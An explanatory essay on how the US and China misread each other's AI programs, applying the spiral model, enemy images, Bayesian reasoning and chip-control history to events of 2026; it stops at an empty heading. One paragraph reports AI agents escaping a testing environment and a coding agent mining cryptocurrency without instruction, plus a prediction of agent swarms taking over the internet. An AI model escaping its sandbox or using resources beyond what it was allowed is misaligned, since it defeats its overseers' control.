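# How Rival States Misread Each Other's AI Programs: The Spiral Model, Enemy Images and Mirror Imaging

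## The theories and the two AI programs

Governments that compete in arms or technology tend to see their own programs as defensive and careful, and a rival's as aggressive and reckless. Political scientists and psychologists began to study this pattern early in the Cold War. They named its parts the security dilemma, the spiral model, the enemy image, the mirror image and mirror imaging. Most of their cases concern armies and nuclear weapons, but scholars now apply the same ideas to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the American and Chinese programs, which are the furthest ahead.

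### September 2026

The pattern was clear in September 2026, in the weeks before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the White House. Early that month, three American security agencies accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It also said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry", as Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*.

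On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown so that safety work could catch up. In the essay, he also argued for continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Editors at the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman complaining of "vicious competition". President Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, but for a different reason. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

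An Associated Press report, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), ran under a headline that each country saw the other as the problem. No official in the report put it that bluntly, but the two positions come close. Trump argued that regulation at home would let China overtake the United States, which makes China the reason not to slow down. According to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Chinese officials regard America as the main source of AI-safety threats and worry that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty as Beijing would see it: if Washington wants help with the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting China's access to the chips such AI needs, what would the cooperation consist of?

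Both governments were still willing to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*), and AI came up again during Xi's visit (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). So the puzzle is that both governments see some danger in AI, but each mostly fails to recognize that the other does too.

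### The security dilemma and its relatives

A security dilemma is usually defined as a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another state less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), when only the United States and the Soviet Union had the atom bomb. Herz starts with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each worries that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less safe, and they have to "prepare for the worst". Because no group ever feels entirely secure, the competition has no natural stopping point, and it can arise even if nobody wants war.

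The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea, which he called "Hobbesian fear", in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He put more weight than Herz on what leaders can perceive. In his account, leaders vividly feel their own fear of the other side and know that they mean no harm, so they cannot see why the other side would fear them. He was also more pessimistic than Herz in that, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, he saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion.

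Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's security dilemma to AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025). Xiao describes the dilemma as having four features: an international system with no central authority, uncertainty about intentions, competitive steps that each side takes to protect itself, and a loss of security for everyone. Xiao argues that the US–China case has all four. No binding treaty covers AI. Chinese industrial plans such as "Made in China 2025" made Washington wary, and it responded with export controls, screening of foreign investment and a blacklist of Chinese firms, citing national security. Beijing sees these measures as an effort to contain China and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress.

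That fairly describes how the measures look from each capital, but it doesn't establish that both governments are acting out of fear, which a skeptic in either one would dispute. The literature has two opposed accounts of their motives.

The **spiral model**, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out, describes conflict that grows because states that want only security mistake each other's defensive moves for aggression. Each responds with more precautions, and hostility rises although neither side intended it. In the **deterrence model**, conflict comes from an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness, so restraint makes matters worse. Which model fits depends on the kind of state. A **security-seeking state** arms only because it is afraid. A **greedy state** wants gains beyond its security and would arm even if it felt safe. Because both arm, they can look alike from outside,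 but they call for opposite treatment. **Reassurance**, meaning acts meant to convince others that a state seeks only security, may calm a frightened rival but encourage a greedy one.

An **enemy image** is a fixed picture of a rival as hostile that people use to explain everything the rival does, including its friendly acts. They see a concession as a trick, or as a sign that pressure is working. New information does little to change the picture, because they can interpret it to fit. The *Global Times* editorial on Amodei's essay resembles this pattern, since it treated the call for a slowdown as a cover for containment. But the essay did contain proposals to hold China back, so the editorial's suspicion had some evidence behind it even if it came from an enemy image.

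The last two terms sound alike but mean different things. A **mirror image** is a finding that two rivals hold nearly the same bad picture of each other and nearly the same good picture of themselves. Researchers have to compare opinion on both sides to establish one. They would have an example if Americans believed that Chinese laboratories cut corners and Chinese officials believed the same of American ones. People who hold such views exaggerate how different the two sides are. **Mirror imaging** is the error an analyst makes by assuming that a rival thinks and wants as the analyst's own country does. An American analyst would make this error by concluding that Beijing must be racing toward some particular kind of AI because American companies are. Mirror imaging leads analysts to overlook real differences between the two sides.

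### Who builds AI in each country

In both countries, companies build the most advanced systems, often called frontier AI. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Most keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Many are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. They have raised their plans since.

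The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance. They work with far less computing power, about one-seventh of America's according to an estimate cited by the Hindustan Times, partly because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. Chinese engineers have put much of their effort into using hardware more efficiently. Most of the leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and adapt them, and the companies hope to earn money from the services around them. Brookings also describes a Chinese emphasis on putting AI into phones, cars, factories and robots.

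Washington influences this industry mainly from outside, through export controls and pressure or encouragement from the White House. The companies and the president sometimes disagree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Within days, Trump called AI's risks a "hoax" and claimed that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On China, the companies' views are closer to the government's. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models there and have said that national security requires the United States to protect its lead.

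The Chinese government steers AI more directly. Its "AI Plus" program is a national strategy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. Companies must put public-facing AI services through a government security review and register them before launch, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. After Washington loosened its controls on one type of advanced chip, Beijing limited imports of that chip to protect its own chipmakers. But several agencies share the oversight of AI, and American officials have found it hard to work out whom to negotiate with. Talking about "the Chinese program" or "the American program" as if each had one decision-maker therefore simplifies considerably.

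Officials in both capitals express ambition as well as good will when they describe their aims for AI, so a foreign reader looking for proof of either can find it in either capital's documents. The American government writes of winning the race in its AI Action Plan, and Trump has said that winning would help with AI's risks. In an essay that September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI should serve "the well-being of all humanity", with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline requirement. But Chen also called AI a new arena of rivalry among major powers and quoted Xi on "seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

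Observers disagree about one of these aims. In the Brookings account, Chinese developers talk about AGI less than Americans do, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. By September the Hindustan Times had reported that Chinese laboratories are as focused as their American rivals on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The later report may reflect a change during the year. Both may also be right, if the Hindustan Times is describing the ambitions of particular laboratories and Brookings is describing where most of the industry's effort and the state's support go.

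### Two different fears

When officials or executives in either country call the other's AI dangerous, they may fear hostile use, in which the rival builds powerful AI and uses it against them. Or they may fear **loss of control**, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Specialists already separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Xiao cites, lists malicious use and malfunction as different classes of risk, with a third class for risks to society as a whole.

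Chen's essay is largely about hostile use. The first of its six risks is that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread political rumors. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. Martin points out that Chen did not mention China's own offensive cyber operations, which Beijing denies and Western researchers have repeatedly documented. Americans made similar charges that month about the copying of American models and the danger of a Chinese lead. Anthropic also alleged that users from China's armed forces and defense companies had entered weapons plans into Claude.

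People in both countries also feared losing control of AI. A Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped their testing environment. The day after Chen's essay appeared, China's internet authority issued a new governance framework that names loss of control as a core risk, though it is guidance rather than law. Alibaba had disclosed in 2025 that one of its own coding agents mined cryptocurrency without being told to. In the United States, Amodei predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down.

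People often conflate the two fears, and the response to Amodei's essay shows why that causes trouble. He argues for a slowdown mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI, and for chip restrictions mainly because of what a hostile China might do with a lead. Chinese commentators took the argument about China to be the real reason for the proposed slowdown.

The two fears also differ in what would reduce them. Hostile use depends on the rival's aims and strength, so proof of peaceful aims and a lead of one's own should both help. Loss of control depends on how careful the rival's engineers are. A well-meaning laboratory can have a disastrous accident, which may harm its neighbors as much as its owners. Being ahead does not directly protect against such an accident. A lead can help if the leader uses it to slow down and test more, but then the argument that winning makes AI safer depends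 on the leader being the more careful side, and each side believes it is more careful than the other.

Herz and the writers who followed him built their theories for the first fear. Herz's groups worry about being "attacked, subjected, dominated, or annihilated", all things that others do on purpose, so the evidence that mattered was about intentions. One kind is **distinguishability**, or how easily an observer can tell a defensive or civilian capability from an offensive or military one. Another is the **costly signal**, an act that shows good intentions because a state with bad ones would lose too much by imitating it.

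With AI, a state can misread its rival's safety measures as well as its intentions. A **safety measure** here is anything people do to keep an AI system from causing serious harm, such as testing, monitoring, delaying work or halting a training run. Much of this happens inside companies, where outsiders can observe little of it. A rival may never notice that engineers stopped a training run for safety reasons, or may mistake the delay for a technical failure. A state can also trust its rival's intentions but not its safety measures. For example, Washington could come to believe that Beijing wants only security and still expect a Chinese laboratory to lose control of its systems, and Beijing could think the same about the United States.

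Governments may be able to deal with control separately. In 2024 the United States and China both declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, though they agreed on little else about AI. But such a declaration is easy to make and doesn't show either side what the other is actually doing. How do the classic theories change when a state misreads how careful its rival is, as well as what its rival intends? And what will each side do if it believes only it is being careful?

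## How defensive moves come to be read as threats

Robert Jervis set out the spiral model in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). It begins with a state that arms to protect itself because it is afraid. Few weapons are useful only for protection, so the state also becomes better able to attack. Jervis writes, in a line quoted by the NonZero Newsletter, that such states "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now commit aggression, and too little because their neighbors feel menaced and arm in turn.

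The mistakes begin when leaders try to explain why the neighbor armed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's chapter, describes them in order. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They blame any aggression they do notice on circumstances, above all the other side's behavior, which they feel left them no choice. They also assume that the other side knows all this. They reason that a rival who knew it was safe would have no innocent reason to arm, so they mistake the hostility they have provoked for unprovoked malice. They then add pressure, because they expect a rival who knows it is in the wrong to back down when challenged. If the rival is actually afraid, the pressure makes it more afraid.

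Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, described "two failures of empathy". Leaders do not see that their arms may alarm others, or that others may arm because they are alarmed. He illustrated this with the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty's only target was armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical warning that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. On this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive intent.

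Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had made a subtler version of the argument before the First World War. He told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but points out that the British often forgot that their own fleet held Germany's colonies and trade hostage.

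Leaders rarely look for this error. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, notes that they know how hard other governments are to read but think their own peaceful intentions are plain. Not every government has an office that reconstructs the adversary's view of the world, though one might expect it. Jervis cites a British effort in the Second World War that had some success. Views of an adversary can still change. By the mid-1970s, 36 percent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive, whereas less than twenty years earlier officers had disagreed only about whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

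### How much a build-up should prove

The error is easier to see with numbers. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief given new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a rival is security-seeking and a 0.3 probability that it is greedy. The rival then builds up its arms, which a greedy state would always do. The new probability that the rival is security-seeking is

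(0.7 × p) / (0.7 × p + 0.3 × 1)

where p is the chance that a security-seeking state would have built up too.

A well-informed observer knows that frightened states usually arm, so sets p at 0.8 and gets 0.56 divided by 0.86, or 0.65. A suspicious observer assumes that a state with peaceful aims would know it had nothing to fear and would seldom arm. This observer sets p at 0.2 and gets 0.14 divided by 0.44, or 0.32. If the rival builds up again, each observer repeats the calculation, starting from their previous result.

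| Observer | Chance that a security-seeking state builds up | Before | After one build-up | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Suspicious | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The two observers began with the same opinion of the rival and saw the same events. They disagree only about how peaceful states behave when frightened. The well-informed observer would have to see about fourteen build-ups before their estimate fell to 0.09. Even the drop to 0.60 may be too large, because the calculation assumes each build-up is independent evidence, and build-ups that come from the same fear are weaker evidence than unrelated ones.

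Suppose two security-seeking states both reason like the suspicious observer, and each builds up once out of fear. Each then puts a probability of 0.68 on the other being greedy, though neither is. Each will probably respond with another build-up, which the other will again read as evidence of greed.

The more a state would lose by wrongly trusting a rival, the less doubt it will tolerate before giving up on restraint. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for better evidence, but one that expects catastrophe if it is cheated will accept almost no doubt about its rival. In the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would remain safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates said that if the Soviets got the bomb first,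 "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

### Spirals without error

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a well-informed observer can rationally come to trust a rival less. In Kydd's model, each of two states is either greedy or security-seeking, and neither knows which the other is or what the other believes about it. Each receives an imperfect private clue that leaves it either trusting or fearful. Kydd compares receiving this clue to intelligence gathering. The states then decide whether to build up and whether to attack.

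Under the conditions that produce a spiral, security-seeking states that trust their rival hold back, while fearful ones build up, as greedy states do. An observer who sees a build-up can therefore conclude that the other state is either greedy or afraid. Either is a reason to worry, since a frightened state may attack if striking first gives it an advantage. Without that advantage, two security-seeking states would never fight in the model. Trust can also grow, because a state that holds back reveals that it is peaceful and unafraid.

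So a spiral can happen without any bias if each side is unsure what the other wants and whether the other trusts it, and if frightened and greedy states have reason to buy the same arms. On Kydd's account, even officials who understand the security dilemma perfectly can have good reason to grow more afraid, so teaching officials about it would do less to prevent spirals than if bias were the only cause.

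Kydd also found that weak states, and states that arms races and war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back to show good intentions. That result doesn't carry over easily to AI. China has far less computing power than the United States but has not held back. One reason may be that AI models, unlike warships, can earn money, so companies would want to build them even without a foreign rival. If so, an AI build-up is weak evidence of a government's motives. With p at 0.95 in the calculation above, two build-ups lower the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.68. A government that treats each new Chinese or American model as revealing intent is probably inferring too much from it.

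Some rivalries would continue even if both sides understood each other. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get that safety. Technology, events outside their control, or fear that the other side's power is growing canXprevent it. If each side feels secure only with the larger army, no agreement can satisfy both. A government that feels secure only while it leads in AI creates the same problem for its rival.

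### Four worlds, and where AI belongs

In his 1978 article, Jervis identifies two variables that determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offense-defense balance, or whether attacking is easier than defending. When defense has the advantage, a state that adds to its strength gains more security than its rival loses. The second is distinguishability, or whether defensive weapons and policies can be told apart from offensive ones. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

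| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first. | A security dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to be safe at once. |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and they get warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

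Nuclear missiles show how much it matters whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A land-based missile could destroy a city in retaliation or destroy enemy missiles in a surprise attack, so a rival who counted missiles could not tell what they were for. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they could not be used against other submarines. Jervis argued that if both superpowers had relied on them, each could have built as many as it wanted without endangering the other. His argument depended on both sides wanting only the ability to retaliate. If leaders believed that larger numbers brought political influence, or that a limited nuclear war was possible, it would again be hard to tell whether a rival's buildup was defensive.

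Beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology itself. According to Jervis, Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, with arms races and strong reasons to mobilize first. Yet he thinks it could have been doubly stable, because France could have made its frontier almost impregnable and even Germany, with strong enemies on both sides, could have defended itself. But their leaders thought offense had the advantage and planned accordingly.

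One can argue for putting AI in any of the four worlds. The case for the doubly dangerous one starts from the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that opposes American chip controls, reports that many officials in Washington hold this view. The essay warns that as companies approach AGI, a government could consider cyber or physical attacks on a rival's data centers. That would be the kind of incentive to strike first that made 1914 so dangerous. An observer also can't easily tell what a model is for, because a model that can write software for a bank can also write it for an army.

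Those who think defense has the advantage can point to how quickly followers catch up. DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the chip controls, which suggests that a lead may not last long enough to exploit. A country with an AI lead would also still face its rival's nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity, a tool that finds flaws helps the people who patch them as well as attackers. If these arguments hold, general-purpose AI belongs in the world where offensive and defensive arms look alike but defense is easier. Each side would still be uneasy, but neither would need to match every advance the other made.

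The two worlds in which observers can tell arms apart fit narrower systems better. Few people would confuse software that picks targets for a drone with software that reads medical scans. If governments could watch for the military kind, they would get warning of an offensive build-up even if offense had the advantage. If defense had the advantage instead, they could mostly ignore each other's civilian AI. The Cairo Review essay comes close to putting China's industry in this doubly stable world. It describes the companies that build China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. But it doesn't explain how a suspicious American official could check this, or how anyone could be sure it would stay true.

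The most advanced general models fit the top row of the table best, because their offensive and defensive uses are so hard to tell apart. Whether offense or defense has the advantage is much less clear, and it may matter less than what leaders believe. When President Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he takes the side of those who wanted a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Leaders who believe this will act as if they live in the doubly dangerous world, even if the technology would allow a safer one.

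### The chip controls

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) uses "dual-use distinguishability", the ease of telling military uses of a technology from civilian ones, to explain American export policy toward China since the 1990s. Kot argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. The same chip looks more threatening in a country whose government can order private companies to serve its aims, or whose civilian and military industries are closely connected.

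For most of that period, Washington approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian buyers and refused sales that would directly and significantly strengthen China's military. That policy only worked if officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. As Xi Jinping's government brought more of Chinese society into its national security plans, American officials lost confidence that they could, and they moved from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country.

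The United States took the largest step on October 7, 2022, when it sharply limited exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. American officials described the move as defensive. The Commerce Department said China's armed forces used supercomputers to help design and test nuclear weapons and advanced missiles. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later denied any intention to hold back China's economy.

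According to Xiao, Beijing saw the controls as containment. People outside China also doubted that the aim was only military. Kot quotes one analyst who thought the rules were meant to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer". An expert on the chip industry told the New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have sounded like "an act of war".

In response, China had restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths by May 2025, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, according to the Cairo Review essay. Washington meanwhile tightened its rules several times. In April 2025, it banned sales of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to satisfy the earlier limits.

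A security-seeking state that had lost its supply of advanced chips would almost certainly try to make its own, and so would a greedy one. By Bayes' rule, Huawei's effort to do so is very weak evidence about China's aims, and it does not prove that the controls were right all along. Beijing's later decision to limit imports of a chip after Washington had loosened the rules on it is also very weak evidence, because a frightened state would not want to depend on a supplier that had already cut it off once.

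Chinese officials face a similar problem in interpreting the controls. If Kot is right, a government that cannot tell civilian buyers from military ones will restrict both, even when its motives are defensive. Such broad controls can still seem hostile, because a country worried only about weapons might be expected to restrict only weapons makers. Kot warns that the argument rests on a single case and may draw too neat a contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. A Chinese analyst could also apply Kot's test to the United States, where, according to the Cairo Review, the leading AI developers work closely with the government.

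Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a kind of spiral in which a state knows that its measures threaten others but takes them anyway for its own security. The controls are closer to this kind than to the simplest version, in which a state does not realize it is threatening anyone, because their purpose was to keep China from getting something it wanted. Chinese officials were right that the rules would hurt, and American officials had some reason to fear what China's army would do with the chips. The two sides dispute the motive, and more information about the rules would not settle that dispute.

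Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a paper on the game theory of conflict, distinguish three problems that people often confuse. Misperception is seeing an adversary's actions imperfectly, mistrust is uncertainty about what the adversary wants or can do, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary believes. Washington published its chip rules, so Beijing had little trouble seeing what Washington had done. Mistrust did most of the damage, and misunderstanding probably added to it whenever American officials assumed that their assurances about decoupling had been enough.

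It is also hard to say where this spiral began. Americans can point to "Made in China 2025" and the growing links between Chinese companies and the armed forces, while Chinese officials can point to the controls. Kot traces the trouble back to the 1990s. People who start with the other side's move will see their own as a response.

A spiral can start even with a product that no government meant as a move. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the chip controls. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), its success made Chinese leaders anxious about falling behind and about threats to official ideology and the government's hold on power. They regulated generative AI at home while building up China's own capabilities. DeepSeek's success then caused similar alarm in the United States, and the race intensified.

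In Zeng's account, security for China's leaders includes keeping the ruling party in power, and a foreign chatbot that answers political questions freely can threaten that without any military use. Americans would be slow to see such a chatbot as a threat, or the Chinese response as defensive. Jervis had noted that security is ambiguous, since it may refer to a country's people, its government or the values they hold. Two states that want only security can still fail to recognize each other's fears, because they are protecting different things.

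### A call for restraint that looked like containment

The reaction to Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026 followed the same pattern, although the essay was only a proposal by a company executive. Amodei asked for a slowdown to keep AI under control and for chip limits to hold back a possibly hostile China. According to ABC News, he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

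In Beijing, the chip limits affected how people read the rest of the essay. The *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" and said it was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Some people with ties to the government were less dismissive of cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defense conference in Beijing that same week that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

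The *Global Times* had some reason to read the essay this way. Someone who wanted only to keep China behind would ask for chip limits, and might also ask for a global slowdown, because a slowdown with the limits still in place could preserve America's lead. The essay therefore gave a Chinese reader little way to tell fear of AI from fear of China. Amodei's earlier writing would not have reassured that reader. In late 2024, according to the Cairo Review, he argued that AI should favor democracies over autocracies and supported limits on access to chips and chipmaking equipment. According to the same article, he had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

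But the American president opposed the proposal, which would be odd if it were an American plan for containment. A slowdown would also have delayed Amodei's own company and probably cost it money, which is some evidence that he meant what he said about safety. Beijing would have been impressed if the proposal had required the United States to give up an advantage over China, but the losses would have fallen mainly on American companies' profits.

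## How an enemy image explains away a rival's caution

A government may notice a rival's safety measure, understand what it does and still not be reassured. The Chinese commentators who dismissed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown knew that he had also asked for cooperation with China, but they had another explanation of why he asked.

People explain an act either by the character of whoever did it or by the circumstances, and psychologists call these explanations attributions. People who hold an enemy image tend to choose the explanation that preserves that image, so they attribute a hostile act to the enemy's nature and a friendly one to weakness, outside pressure or trickery. They tend to attribute their own country's hostile acts to circumstances and its friendly ones to its character.

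If people reason this way consistently, nothing a rival does can count against the image. They see adding troops as aggression, and withdrawing them as a sign that the rival has run out of money or wants its opponents to relax. They could follow the news about a rival for years and learn nothing about its intentions.

### Dulles and the Soviet Union

The best-known study of the pattern concerns John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, started from the idea that leaders act on their picture of a situation, accurate or not. The economist Kenneth Boulding had likewise argued in *National Images and International Systems* that a nation reacts to the hostility it perceives in another, whatever the other feels.

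Holsti coded Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union for four of his judgments: how good or bad the country was overall, how hostile its policy was, how strong it was and how well its policies were succeeding. He then checked which of these judgments rose and fell together.

Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed in the periods when he saw less hostility from it, which suggests that he wasn't learning from Soviet behavior. When he thought Moscow was behaving better, he also tended to think that it was weaker and that its policies were failing. Scholars now call this way of reading an opponent the inherent bad faith model.

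In 1956, for example, Moscow said it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. By that reasoning, a smaller army could make the Soviet Union more dangerous, but he probably would not have found a larger one reassuring either.

The study relies on Dulles's public statements, which were often meant to persuade Congress or allies, so he may have kept his doubts to himself. He could also have been right that Soviet leaders were friendlier when they were weak, in which case the link between weakness and good behavior reflects how the Soviet Union acted rather than how Dulles thought. It is harder to explain that way why his overall opinion stayed so steady, though a person who objected to communism itself might hold a steady opinion for reasons unrelated to foreign policy.

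*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* also finds this habit in his arguments. It examines three cases, including the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death and Soviet efforts at disarmament. An argument is self-sealing if its advocate can reinterpret any challenge as support. Dulles did this by crediting good outcomes to his own efforts and blaming bad ones on factors beyond his control. If Moscow made an offer, he credited American firmness and concluded that the United States should stay firm.

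But according to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, Dulles and President Eisenhower did eventually change their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, though it took them until 1956, three years after Stalin died. That was also the year of the troop cut, so perhaps a leader's general view can soften while he goes on explaining particular acts in the old way. The image in this case was slow to change rather than fixed. Three years is still a long delay when the subject is AI, which changes every few months.

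### The same act by two countries

One statesman's case can't show how common the habit is. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students to judge a list of actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken. The students judged the same or similar actions more favorably when the United States was the one acting, which Oskamp called a double standard.

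In a follow-up, *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, Oskamp and Hartry (1968) collected answers from 320 college freshmen about the same 50 actions by each country. They used factor analysis to find which answers went together. For both countries, the largest group of answers concerned warlike or hostile acts, but the three smaller groups had little in common from one country to the other. So the students had a consistent idea of what a hostile act was, whichever country did it, but they seem to have sorted the other actions differently depending on the country. AI safety rules probably belong with those other actions, since nobody would mistake a testing requirement for an attack, but people can disagree about what kind of action it is.

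The result has held up at least once. *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* describes a later study, which reused the Oskamp statements that still applied and added newer ones. American and French-Canadian students answered parallel questionnaires, and both groups showed a double standard. The Canadians were not judging their own country, so national pride can't be the whole explanation. Belonging to the same alliance may be enough to produce this bias.

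A double standard isn't always a mistake. A student who approves of an American missile base near the Soviet border but condemns a Soviet one near Florida may have reasons to believe that the Soviet government is more likely to start a war. Oskamp's design shows that people judge an act partly by who does it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so. The studies also used students, who have less information than officials and less at stake.

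More information might not help much either. Joyce (1973) reviewed the research in *Relationships Between Information About and Attitudes Toward Other Nations* and concluded that people mainly accept messages that fit what they already expect and want to believe. In one experiment Joyce cites, people learned and remembered material about Russia better when it agreed with their attitude toward the country. Joyce therefore doubted the common assumption that nations will come to like each other as they learn more about each other.

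### Which rivals come to look like enemies

The political scientist Richard Herrmann developed a theory of where such images come from. In his theory, people judge whether another country's goals threaten them or fit with their own, whether it is stronger or weaker than their country, and whether its culture ranks above or below theirs. Each combination of judgments produces a ready-made picture of the other country, such as the four below.

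| Image | Its goals | Its power | Its cultural standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Threatening | About equal | About equal |
| Ally | Compatible | About equal | About equal |
| Imperialist | Threatening | Greater | Greater |
| Colony | Open to exploitation | Less | Lower |

People can therefore see a rival they consider an equal as either an enemy or an ally, depending on what they think it wants. Once they decide that its goals are threatening, they expect its leaders to be united, calculating and capable of elaborate plots, but also likely to back down when they meet strength. They have trouble believing that the rival is cautious because its own people are worried or disagree with one another, and assume instead that its caution is part of a plan.

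Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, tested whether such images work as schemas. A schema is a set of beliefs that people store together, so that someone who learns one part fills in the others without evidence. Their experiments broadly supported the idea. An American who hears only that China is a strong and threatening competitor may therefore assume that its scientists speak for the Communist Party.

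Another experiment from the same year, *Images and policy preferences* (1997), bears on whether images affect policy or merely reflect it. It put people into a simulated international conflict and varied what they learned about the history between the two sides. Those who believed the relationship had been hostile thought worse of their opponents and chose more confrontational policies. Because the experimenters supplied the history, the image can't have been a response to how the opponent behaved. Still, a classroom simulation differs greatly from a cabinet meeting, where officials argue with each other and have files to consult.

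Under Herrmann's theory, the United States and China may hold somewhat different images of each other. The theory predicts that Americans who think China has nearly caught up in AI, and who fear its aims, will see an enemy. Chinese commentators often write of American "hegemony" and "monopoly", which is closer to the imperialist image, in which a stronger power keeps others down and disguises what it is doing. As the gap narrows, the theory would predict that the Chinese image moves closer to the enemy image. That change would not make either side more willing to believe in the other's safety measures.

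### Four safety measures and how the other side explained them

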